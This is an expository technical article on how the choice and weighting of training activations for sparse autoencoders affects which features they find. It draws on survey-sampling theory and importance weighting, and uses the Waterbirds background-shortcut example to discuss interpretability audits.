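# How the choice and weighting of activations affect which features sparse dictionaries find

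## How sparse dictionaries are trained and where sampling enters

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to interpret a larger one. As the larger network processes an input, each of its layers produces a vector, called an activation, for every token of text or patch of image. An SAE rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as French text, a dog's ears or open water.

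Part of the interest in SAEs comes from AI safety. If a network relies on a cue that it should ignore, a dictionary of its activations might reveal this, but only if the dictionary has an entry for that cue. Whoever trains the dictionary first has to choose which activations to use and how much weight to give each one, and these choices may leave it without the entry an auditor needs.

### Features, latents and the loss

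The dictionary is long because networks seem to represent more properties than their layers have dimensions, by letting the directions that represent them overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review the theory and evidence for this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They point out that conventional methods such as principal component analysis find too few directions, because they return at most one per dimension.

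Here, a feature is a property that the studied model represents, whether or not anyone has found it, and a latent is one entry of the trained dictionary. Earlier papers often used "feature" for both. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, separated the two terms, since a latent may match a feature, blend several, or match none. A missing feature is one that no latent represents.

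Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

Here $x$ is the activation and $z$ holds one number per latent. The encoder subtracts an offset from $x$, compares the result with one learned vector per latent, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero (the ReLU function). A latent fires when its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, by that latent's number and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The loss for one activation is

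$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values times a constant $\lambda$. It pushes training towards using only a few latents per activation. Because it grows with the size of the latent values as well as the number that fire, it also pulls every firing latent towards zero. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. They used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

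*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, now labels both L1 and TopK as legacy designs. It recommends BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of firing latents across a batch, and JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. All of these designs still use the squared-error term.

### One training step

Training begins with a pool of activations from one layer. Neighbouring tokens in a document give similar vectors, so the SAELens library collects activations in a buffer, shuffles them, hands out half as training batches and refills the buffer with new ones. Each training step uses one batch, which holds 4,096 activations in Gemma Scope and 131,072 in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments. The SAE encodes and decodes every vector in the batch, and the program averages the loss over them. The program then calculates how a small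 change to each parameter would alter this average, and an optimiser (usually Adam) adjusts the parameters to lower it. Finally, the program rescales each decoder column to length one, because otherwise training could reduce the L1 penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to compensate. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens, or nearly a million steps.

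Sampling matters because of the averaging. Each activation pushes the dictionary towards directions that would rebuild it better, and the update is the mean of all these pushes. Suppose that a property appears in one activation per million. At a batch size of 4,096 it turns up in about one batch in 244, and there it is one vector among 4,096. In the batches between, a latent devoted to that property does not fire and the reconstruction loss gives it no gradient. (Latents that stay silent for too long count as dead, and many training recipes add a term to revive them.)

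### A classifier that relies on water

A standard test case for hidden cues is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for the purpose. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set the background nearly always agrees with the bird, as the counts in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) show:

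| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of these images. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50, a common image network, in the ordinary way. It classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. When they stopped training early, average accuracy was 93.8% and accuracy on the worst group fell to 6.7%.

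Water is a background shortcut here, meaning a cue outside the object that the model uses because it correlated with the label in training. Average accuracy hides this reliance. Sagawa and colleagues could measure the damage because they had planted the cue themselves and knew which group each image belonged to. An auditor of a real classifier has no such groups. A probe wouldn't help much either, since it is a small classifier trained to read a named property from the activations, and someone has to think of water first. An SAE doesn't require anyone to name the cue in advance. If one latent fires on patches of lake and pushes the output towards "waterbird", an auditor can notice it, set it to zero and see whether the prediction changes.

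Water is the background in 1,241 of the dataset's 4,795 training images, about a quarter, so plain sampling by frequency is unlikely to leave out water, though a more selective rule could. The bird and background don't match in only 240 images, and these rare images expose the shortcut.

### Where the choice of activations enters

An SAE's designer controls which activations it trains on, and how much each one counts, through five choices: the corpus, which positions to keep, how to rescale vectors by norm, the probability of drawing each vector, and each vector's weight in the loss.

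The first choice is which text to train on. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of Google's earlier Gemma 1 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead used FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web text, for SAEs on chat-tuned Qwen3 models. For the chat-tuned models in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues took SAEs trained on pretraining text and trained them further on conversations, with replies that the models had generated. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), Muhamed, Diab and Smith chose text on specific subjects because they worried that general-purpose dictionaries miss rare concepts. They started from a small set of examples on one subject, such as physics or toxic language, retrieved similar text from a large corpus and continued training on that.

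The next choice is which positions within each input to use. Gemma Scope leaves out the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and the padding that fills up short ones. But the SAELens guide's example for a film-review classifier pads every short review to 256 tokens and then trains on all positions, including the padding. Positions also have to be chosen for image models. In the setup of *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), a vision transformer turns each picture into 14 × 14 patch vectors plus one summary vector, the CLS token. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained on 100 million patch vectors. An auditor of the bird classifier who kept only the CLS token would detect water only to the extent that this token contains information about it. Keeping only the patches on the bird would remove most of the information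 about water, though perhaps not all, since a transformer mixes information between patches.

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) trained some SAEs only on a vision transformer's unusually long patch vectors, or only on its registers, which are extra tokens that correspond to no patch. Their reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.63 with the original vectors, lower than that of SAEs trained on all tokens. Almost none of their latents were dead, so a dictionary can use nearly all its latents and still cover only a small part of the model.

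Rescaling activation vectors changes how much each one counts in the loss. Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so at equal relative error a vector ten times as long contributes a hundred times as much. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 small the first token's activation is more than ten times as long as the others. In the 64-token texts they used, that one token could supply about 60% of the total error, though the real share would be smaller because first tokens are also unusually easy to reconstruct. They therefore scaled every vector to length one, which in their words makes importance uniform "rather than weighted by norm". Gemma Scope divides all vectors from a given site by the same number, which makes layers comparable with one another but leaves long vectors as dominant within their layer as before.

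Most SAE recipes then draw roughly evenly from the remaining pool. A designer could instead draw some activations more often than others, or exclude some entirely. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite of SAEs for Qwen models, filters out activations with extremely large norm to keep training stable. In two of the models, these activations belong mostly to the first token of each sequence. Their inclusion probability, the chance that a given activation enters the training sample, is zero, so the dictionary cannot learn anything that the model represents only in those activations.

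The last entry point is the loss weight, a number that multiplies one activation's contribution to the loss. Muhamed and colleagues use weights that depend on the error. Their tilted loss over a batch of $N$ activations is

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e^{\,t L(x_i)}\right)$$

In the gradient, each activation's weight is proportional to $e^{tL(x_i)}$. At $t = 1$, an activation whose loss is 3 higher than another's gets about twenty times the weight. As $t$ grows, training focuses increasingly on the worst-reconstructed activations, where the authors expect to find rare concepts. That expectation could fail, since an activation can also be hard to reconstruct because it is noisy.

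### Corrected and uncorrected weighting

Unequal sampling can serve two different purposes. Suppose an auditor draws water patches ten times as often as other patches. If she also divides each water patch's contribution to the loss by ten, training still aims to minimize the average loss over the original pool. The sampling changes how often water appears and how noisy the estimate of that average is, but not how much water matters overall. This is called corrected weighting, because each contribution is offset by the probability of drawing it. If she leaves out the division, the weighting is uncorrected, and each water patch counts ten times as much as before in the average that training aims to minimize.

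Loss weights on an evenly drawn sample and the tilted loss are also uncorrected. Rescaling each vector by its norm has a similar effect, though it isn't called weighting. Uncorrected weighting suits someone who wants the dictionary to use more latents for water, but someone who samples unevenly to save computation will want the correction.

### Rules for which latents fire

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU also involve selection, but they act after sampling. TopK, for example, determines only which latents can help reconstruct an activation that is already in the batch.

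A dictionary's firing rule can also hide features. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each rule suits features of a certain shape. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on one side of a flat boundary, so they do badly on a concept that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. In tests on artificial clusters of points, latents of both designs failed to pick out such a concept cleanly. The boundary stays flat however many examples of the concept are sampled.

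The distinction matters most for methods called "relevance-aware". Several of them use gradients when deciding which latents fire, favouring those with a large estimated effect on the model's output, but leave the pool of activations and the loss weights unchanged. End-to-end training, which McDougall and colleagues apply to a few of their SAEs as a finishing step, adds a penalty when the reconstruction alters the model's predictions. Success with either approach is not evidence for sampling activations by their relevance.

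### Three ways to miss the water

An auditor who finishes her work on the bird classifier without finding a water latent may have run into any of three failures.

The water feature may be missing from the training sample, perhaps because the photographs showed birds in forests or because a filter removed the background patches. A larger dictionary would not help in that case, because it would still have no activations from which to learn a water latent.

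Alternatively, the sample may have contained water, but no latent came to represent it. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training may lower the average loss more by using them for other concepts. Muhamed and colleagues cite Anthropic's dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, which had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller things such as coffee shops or street intersections. They also cite an estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens may require a dictionary of a billion latents.

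The third possibility is that the latent exists and nobody looked at it. Gemma Scope contains more than 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping. A person who examined one per minute for eight hours every day would need about 170 years. Auditors therefore have to rank the latents, for instance by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on a behaviour chosen in advance, and inspect those at the top. The latent for a shortcut that nobody suspects can rank too low to be inspected.

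Changing the sampling rule can help with the first two failures but not the third. Waterbirds has labeled backgrounds, so one can distinguish the three failures there. A probe on the raw activations shows whether the model represents water at that layer. Counting the water patches in the training sample shows whether there were enough for the dictionary to learn the feature. To look for a water latent, one can use a test from Gao and colleagues, which fits a one-variable classifier to each latent and records the best score. If some latent predicts water well, the dictionary learned the feature and the search missed it. If none does, even though the probe succeeded and the sample contained many water patches, no single latent represents water.

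## What survey statistics says about undersampled cases

A dictionary is trained on a sample from a much larger pool of activations. Since the early twentieth century, survey statisticians have studied what happens when some members of a population are less likely than others to be sampled. Their theory covers how to correct for unequal sampling, when correction is impossible, and how likely a sample is to miss a rare group entirely. But they developed it to estimate averages and totals, not to find unknown features.

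### Inclusion probabilities

Take a population of $N$ units, each with a number $y_i$ attached. The units might be households and their incomes, or activations and their reconstruction losses. Let $\pi_i$ be the inclusion probability of unit $i$. If every possible sample of $n$ units is equally likely, each unit has $\pi_i = n/N$. For samples in which the chances differ, Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave an estimator of the population total:

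$$\hat{T} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $S$ is the sample. A unit with an inclusion probability of 1/50 counts fifty times, because it represents itself and 49 others that were not sampled. The corrected weighting in the previous section applies this estimator to the training loss.

The proof that it gives the right total on average is short. Let $I_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ enters the sample and 0 if it doesn't. The $I_i$ are the only random quantities in the formula, and the mean of each one is $\pi_i$. Therefore

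$$E[\hat{T}] = E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i\,\frac{y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Statisticians call such an estimator unbiased because its average over all the samples the rule could produce equals the true total. An estimate from any single sample can still be far off.

### Units that the sample can never include

The cancellation in the proof requires every $\pi_i$ to be above zero. Aronow and Samii note in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that unbiased estimation of totals is impossible otherwise. Suppose two populations have different totals but differ only in units with an inclusion probability of zero. The sampling rule produces the same samples from both, with the same probabilities, so any estimate computed from the sample has the same distribution for both and can't be unbiased for both. Weighting can't fix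 this, because weights apply only to units in the sample.

Undercoverage is the survey term for a sampling list that omits part of the population. Let $c$ be the share of the population on the list, $\bar{Y}_C$ the average of the covered units and $\bar{Y}_U$ the average of the others. The average of the whole population is $\bar{Y} = c\,\bar{Y}_C + (1-c)\,\bar{Y}_U$, so a survey that reaches only the covered units has a bias of

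$$\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y} = (1-c)(\bar{Y}_C - \bar{Y}_U)$$

The bias depends on how many units the list omits and how much they differ from the rest. Researchers rarely know either. Eckman and Kreuter (2013), in *Undercoverage Rates and Undercoverage Bias in Traditional Housing Unit Listing*, measured both for an American survey on families and fertility. They sent staff to list the homes again in areas where the survey had already listed homes and interviewed residents. The new lists missed an estimated 13.6% of the homes. The survey had interviews from some of these missed homes, so Eckman and Kreuter could calculate the effect of leaving them out. They found significant bias in estimates of birth control use, pregnancies and income.

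*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) describes cut-off sampling, in which the survey designer deliberately excludes every unit above or below a threshold. The Qwen team's filter on activations with extremely large norm fits this description. Unlike most survey researchers, someone who has trained a dictionary can run it on the excluded activations and see how badly it does.

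She should look at those activations separately, because they would barely affect the overall average. Suppose a filter removes 100 activations out of a million, and the dictionary's relative reconstruction error is 0.1 on the rest but 1.0 on those 100. By the formula, the bias is 0.0001 × (0.1 − 1.0), or −0.00009. The true error is then 0.10009, barely above the measured 0.1, even though the dictionary has failed completely on the excluded group.

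### Sampling in proportion to size

Surveys often give larger units a better chance of entering the sample. If $z_i$ is the size of unit $i$, for example a firm's number of employees, the designer sets the unit's inclusion probability to $\pi_i = n z_i / \sum_j z_j$, where $n$ is the sample size. This works well when the quantity of interest, $y_i$, is roughly proportional to size, because $y_i/\pi_i$ is then nearly the same for every unit and almost any sample gives nearly the right total.

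Without the division by $\pi_i$, the sample is size-biased. If one family has one child and another has five, the average is three children per family. But a researcher who asks all six children how many children are in their family gets one answer of 1 and five answers of 5, which average 4.3. In general, size-biased sampling replaces the average size with the average of the squared sizes divided by the average size.

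For activations, the size could be the norm or an estimate of output relevance. If the activations that carry a shortcut have a fifth of the average norm, sampling by norm draws them a fifth as often as uniform sampling would. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* specifies a strictly positive size for every unit, but an estimate of relevance can be zero for an activation that does matter, and sampling by relevance would then never draw it. A simple safeguard is to draw a tenth of the sample uniformly, which gives every activation at least about a tenth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling.

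### Dividing a sample between groups

When a designer can sort the population into groups before sampling, which statisticians call strata, she can decide how much of the sample each group gets. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, derived the division that makes the estimate of the overall total most precise. If group $h$ has $N_h$ units whose values have a standard deviation of $S_h$, its share of a sample of $n$ is

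$$n_h = n\,\frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_k N_k S_k}$$

The rule is named after Neyman, but Fienberg and Tanur (1995) note in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling* that the Russian statistician Tchouproff had the idea first and that Neyman failed to acknowledge it.

Neyman's formula gives more of the sample to groups that are large or varied. Suppose a pool has 990,000 ordinary activations and 10,000 unusual ones whose losses have ten times the standard deviation. In a sample of 10,000, proportional allocation would give the unusual group 100 places, while Neyman's formula would give it about 917.

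Neyman's example was a survey of Polish workers. Some districts had many workers and others very few, so sampling the same percentage of both would have wasted effort. But Neyman advised against always leaving out the districts where workers were, say, 5% of the population. Together, those districts could contain as many workers as the industrial ones, and the workers' families there might live quite differently. The same caution applies to leaving out activations with low norm or low estimated relevance. Each may contribute little, but there can be very many of them, and they may carry features that the others lack.

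For very small groups, however, Neyman's allocation does little. A group of 100 activations in a million, again with ten times the usual variation, gets about 10 places in a sample of 10,000. This allocation is best for estimating the overall total, to which such a small group contributes little. To study the group itself, researchers have to oversample it. Eckman and Kreuter did this when they chose areas for their second listing. Out of 104 areas, they took all 40 with features that earlier studies had linked to missed homes, such as many trailers or small apartment buildings, and only 9 of the other 64. To describe all 104 areas from this sample, each of the 9 has to count about seven times.

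### A shortcut in 100 of a million activations

A vision transformer that divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches produces about 940,000 patch activations from the Waterbirds training set, so a pool of one million is realistic for a small audit. Suppose 100 of the million activations carry a rare shortcut, perhaps a photographer's mark in the corner of 100 pictures, and the dictionary trains on a sample of 10,000.

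Under uniform sampling each activation has an inclusion probability of 1%, so the sample contains one of the 100 on average, and the chance that it contains none is about $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. If the sampling rule favours other activations and cuts the inclusion probability of these 100 to 0.2%, the chance of drawing none rises to about $0.998^{100}$, or 0.82. If the rule instead raises their inclusion probability to 50%, the sample contains about 50 of them and the chance of missing them all is negligible. The other activations then lose only about 50 of the 10,000 places in the sample.

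The table also shows Horvitz–Thompson estimates of how many activations in the pool carry the shortcut. The true number is 100.

| Inclusion probability of the 100 | Expected number in sample | Chance of none | Weight of each one drawn | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.82 | 500 | 223 |
| 1% (uniform) | 1 | 0.37 | 100 | 99 |
| 50% | 50 | about 0 | 2 | 10 |

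All three estimates are unbiased because the weights of the drawn shortcut activations add up, on average, to 100 out of a million in each case. Corrected oversampling makes it almost certain that the dictionary trains on examples of the shortcut, but the shortcut's average weight in the loss stays at 0.01%.

These figures apply when the rule picks activations one at a time. Picking whole documents or images can make it much more likely that the sample misses every shortcut activation. Suppose the million activations come from 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the sample consists of 10 complete documents. If each of the 100 shortcut activations is in a different document, the chance of missing them all is about 0.35. If all 100 are in one document, it is 0.99. Shuffling the activations afterwards doesn't help, because it doesn't change which documents are in the sample. Neyman gave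 similar advice about censuses, saying that to sample 15% of a population, it is much safer to draw 3,000 small units than 30 large ones.

At the scale of the largest dictionaries, a feature that occurs in one activation in 10,000 would not be absent. The smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, which would include about 400,000 examples of it. A uniform sample of 4 billion tokens has a 0.37 chance of missing a feature that occurs about once in that many tokens, and a smaller chance of missing a more common one. Complete absence is therefore mainly a risk with small pools, extremely rare features and rules that exclude activations outright.

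### Basu's elephants

In the first row of the table, the estimate is zero 82% of the time and at least 500 otherwise. It averages 100 but can never equal 100. Basu (1971), in *The Circus Example*, made the same point with a story. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Records from three years earlier show that an elephant called Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

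The circus statistician objects that this method is biased, and the two agree to choose the elephant at random, with a probability of 99/100 for Sambo and 1/4900 for each of the others. They draw Sambo. The owner is about to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 when the statistician explains that the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If Sambo weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate for the whole herd is 4.04 tonnes. The owner asks what would have happened if they had drawn Jumbo, the big elephant. The statistician loses the job after replying that they would have multiplied Jumbo's weight by 4,900, which gives 29,400 tonnes if Jumbo weighs 6 tonnes.

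The estimate is exactly right on average over all possible draws, but every single draw gives an absurd answer because the sampling probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. If the probabilities had been proportional to the old weights, Sambo's probability would have been 1/50, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would have been 50 times Sambo's weight, the same as the owner's figure.

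Weighting that is correct on average over all possible samples gives little assurance to someone training a dictionary, who usually draws only one sample or a few. A rule that makes the shortcut five times rarer and gives each remaining example five times the weight is unbiased, but four out of five dictionaries would train without seeing the shortcut.

### Why a large sample may not help

It is natural to hope that enough data will make up for uneven sampling. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed how badly this can fail for averages. For any sample of $n$ units from a population of $N$, however it came about,

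$$\bar{y}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{Y} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

where $f = n/N$ is the fraction sampled, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $y$ in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a unit's value and whether it is in the sample. The identity is pure algebra and needs no assumptions about how the sample arose. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ to around $1/\sqrt{N}$, which becomes tiny in a large population. When people decide for themselves whether to respond, nothing forces $\rho$ to shrink.

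Meng used a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election to estimate $\rho$ for support for Donald Trump, and got about −0.005. Even with a correlation that small, responses from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400. In a tied race, response rates of 0.95% among Trump's supporters and 1.05% among everyone else would produce this correlation. The usual formula would give a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points, when the real one is about 5 points.

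For a rare group, even smaller correlations matter. In the example of 100 activations in a million, the fivefold cut corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.0008. If both the pool and the sample were a hundred times larger, the sample would contain about 20 of the 10,000 shortcut activations. The shortcut would then be unlikely to be missing from the sample, but its share of the sample would still be only a fifth of its share of the pool. Whether 20 examples are enough depends on how training divides a limited number of latents among competing features. If the inclusion probability is zero, increasing the size of the pool and sample fixes neither the absence nor the underrepresentation.

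Meng also doubts that weights can correct large datasets of this kind. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator requires the true inclusion probabilities, which nobody knows when people select themselves, and underestimating a small probability produces a very large weight. People who train dictionaries choose the rule that draws activations from the pool, so they can record every probability at that step. But they don't know how the pool relates to everything the model will encounter in use. If the corpus is educational web text and the model is mostly used for conversations, no one knows how likely a given conversation was to be represented.

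### Unknown features have no strata

Survey theory applies exactly to one part of dictionary training, which is estimating the average loss of a fixed dictionary. Such a dictionary has a definite loss on each activation, so its average loss over the pool is an ordinary population mean. *Learning from Survey Training Samples* (2016) applies Horvitz–Thompson weights to a classifier's errors in the same way and obtains an unbiased estimate of its error on the full dataset. *Properties of Design-Based Functional Principal Components Analysis* (2008) uses the weights to find principal components, which are directions that depend only on population averages. A sparse dictionary is found by a search rather than calculated from such averages by a formula, and a good estimate of the average loss doesn't guarantee that the search will find a particular direction.

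An auditor wants to know whether any activation carries a shortcut. If each activation scores 1 when it carries the shortcut and 0 when it doesn't, she is asking for the maximum score, whereas Meng's identity concerns the mean. Meng describes defining a similar measure of data quality for maximums and minimums as an open problem.

The biggest difference is that stratified sampling requires the designer to know each unit's group before drawing the sample. Neyman could sort Polish districts by their number of workers, and an auditor of Waterbirds can sort images by background because the dataset has labels, but an auditor can't define a stratum for a shortcut that no one suspects.

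Neyman discussed a similar case, in which the Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had to choose which records of the 1921 census to keep before the originals were destroyed, without knowing what later researchers would want to study. Neyman argued that in such a situation one should sample each group in proportion to its size, because a wrong adjustment can make the estimates worse than no adjustment. This is good advice for estimating averages, but proportional sampling misses the 100 activations 37% of the time.

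A designer can still use known groups, such as image classes or clusters of similar activations, as stand-ins for the unknown shortcut and hope that it is concentrated in one of them. Suppose she picks a group of 10,000 activations out of the million and gives it half of her 10,000 sample places. If 80 of the 100 shortcut activations are in that group, she can expect to draw about 40 of them. If none are, each shortcut activation's chance of being drawn falls from 1% to about 0.5%, and the chance of drawing none of them rises from 0.37 to 0.60.

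## What importance weights correct and what they cost

An auditor who draws half of her sample from one suspicious group has to decide whether to undo that emphasis by applying importance weights to the loss. The weights restore the original training target, but they can make the updates noisier, and some of the usual ways to reduce the noise bring back part of the distortion.

### The identity for a training gradient

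Let $p(x)$ be the share of activation $x$ in the average that training should minimise, which is $1/N$ for a plain average over $N$ activations. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the sampling rule draws $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient of its loss. If the program multiplies each gradient by $p(x)/q(x)$, the expected result is

$$E_q\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x)\right] = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,g(x)$$

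The $q(x)$ cancels, as the inclusion probability does in the Horvitz–Thompson proof. This holds at every step, whatever the dictionary has learned, so a designer can change $q$ during training. As in that proof, every activation in the target must have a known probability above zero.

In SAE training, the weight has to multiply the entire loss for the identity to hold. If it multiplies only the reconstruction error, an activation with a weight of 10 gets a sparsity penalty a tenth as strong relative to its error, and more latents will tend to fire on it. BatchTopK can also break the identity, because it keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, which makes the reconstruction of one activation depend on the others in the batch. If water patches have large latent values, fewer latents fire on the other patches in a batch with many water patches, and weighting the loss afterwards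 doesn't correct this.

Even when the identity holds, training may take a different path. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Noisier gradients therefore lead to smaller steps, even if the average gradient is the same.

### Training without the factor

Without the factor, the expected gradient is $\sum_x q(x)\,g(x)$, which is the gradient of the uncorrected average. If water patches make up a quarter of the pool and the rule draws each one ten times as often as each non-water patch, they have 77% of the weight in that average.

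The new target can be less obvious when the sampling rule depends on the dictionary. If the rule draws activations in proportion to their current loss $L(x)$, the expected gradient is proportional to $\sum_x L(x)\,g(x)$, which is the gradient of half the sum of squared losses. An activation with three times the loss of another therefore contributes nine times as much to the target. *Biased Importance Sampling for Deep Neural Network Training* (2017) deliberately uses a target of this kind, a soft version of the maximum loss.

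### Variance and effective sample size

The cost of correction is in the variance. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives a formula that applies to any one coordinate $f(x)$ of the gradient. With mean $\mu$ and weight $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, the variance of a single weighted draw is

$$\sigma_q^2 = E_q\left[w(x)^2 f(x)^2\right] - \mu^2 = E_p\left[w(x)\,f(x)^2\right] - \mu^2$$

In the last expression, each activation's squared value is multiplied by its weight. If the rule draws an activation a fifth as often as uniform sampling would, its weight is 5 and it adds five times as much to the first term, while activations that the rule oversamples add less. The variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\,|f(x)|$, so a rule that favours activations with large gradients can reduce noise. A rule that favours the wrong activations increases the noise, and for continuous distributions the variance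 can be infinite.

Effective sample size expresses this cost as a number of draws. Suppose that $n$ independent values all have variance $\sigma^2$ and that their weights are fixed. The variance of their weighted mean is $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. An unweighted mean of $n_e$ values has variance $\sigma^2/n_e$, so the two are equally precise when

$$n_e = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

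If 9,990 of 10,000 draws have a weight of 1 and the other 10 have a weight of 100, the weights add up to 10,990 and their squares to 109,990. The effective sample size is therefore $10{,}990^2/109{,}990$, or about 1,098. The ten heavy draws have 9% of the total weight but account for 91% of the sum of squares. A random batch of 4,096 would contain about four of them, typically between two and six, so their influence on the dictionary could triple from one step to the next.

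The formula assumes that the values are unrelated to the weights, but Owen points out that in importance sampling they are usually related. In his example, he estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. This happened in 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Owen first drew every task's length from a distribution with four times the original mean. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one of the 10,000 draws had 43% of the weight.

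He then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date, and made 200,000 draws. The effective sample size was about 7,470, less than 4% of the draws, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation. Most of the precision was lost on outcomes that didn't matter for the question. A low effective sample size is more worrying for a dictionary, because it has to reconstruct all kinds of activations.

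### Clipping, mixing and normalising

Clipping, the simplest remedy for large weights, replaces every weight above a limit with that limit. The table compares clipping with two alternatives on the example above.

| Treatment | Heavy-group draws in 10,000 | Weight relative to other draws | Group's share of total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full correction | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 1,098 |
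| Clipping at 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.0% | 9,264 |
| No correction | 10 | 1 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Tenth of sample drawn from target, full correction | about 100 | about 10 | 9.1% | about 6,000 |

Effective sample size measures how evenly the weights are spread, not whether they lead to the right target. Clipping improves it by taking weight away from activations that the sampling rule already neglects. Omitting the weights gives the highest effective sample size, even though those activations then have about a ninetieth of their proper share.

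The choice of limit is a matter of judgement. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* (2026) uses $\sqrt{n}$ times the expected weight, where $n$ is the number of draws. For 10,000 draws, the limit is 100 times that weight, so it would leave every weight in the example unchanged.

The last row of the table uses the safeguard from the previous section, which Owen calls a defensive mixture. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the sample comes from the target distribution, $q(x)$ is at least $\alpha\,p(x)$, so no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the sample contains about 100 examples from the group instead of 10, and the group keeps its full share of the loss. A defensive mixture is therefore clearly better than clipping for someone worried about missing features.

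Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum by the sum of the weights instead of the number of draws. It is useful when a designer knows the sampling probabilities only up to a constant, for example when she hasn't summed the relevance scores over the pool. The estimate is biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. In dictionary training, if the program normalises each batch separately, the relevant sample is the batch, so training for more steps doesn't remove the bias. Larger batches would reduce it, and a fixed divisor would remove it.

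Self-normalisation can also give poor estimates for rare events. *Structured Neural SDEs for Functional Calibration* reports markedly worse estimates with it, because some simulated paths had large weights but never reached the event. These paths increased the denominator without adding to the numerator. In a batch of activations, a heavily weighted activation unrelated to a rare shortcut would shrink the shortcut's contribution in the same way.

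### Sampling by squared norm

Sampling by squared length has a respectable history in the approximation of large matrices. Frieze, Kannan and Vempala (1998), in *Fast Monte-Carlo Algorithms for finding low-rank approximations*, wanted to find the main directions of a matrix without decomposing all of it. Let the rows $a_i$ of a matrix $A$ be activations. The matrix $A^\top A$, which is the second-moment matrix apart from a factor of $N$, records how much squared length the data have along each direction. Let $\|A\|_F^2$ be the total squared length of all the rows. The method makes $s$ draws, picking row $i$ each time with probability

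$$P_i = \frac{\|a_i\|^2}{\|A\|_F^2}$$

and divides each drawn row by $\sqrt{sP_i}$. If $S$ is the matrix of rescaled rows, then

$$E[S^\top S] = s\sum_i P_i\,\frac{a_i a_i^\top}{sP_i} = A^\top A$$

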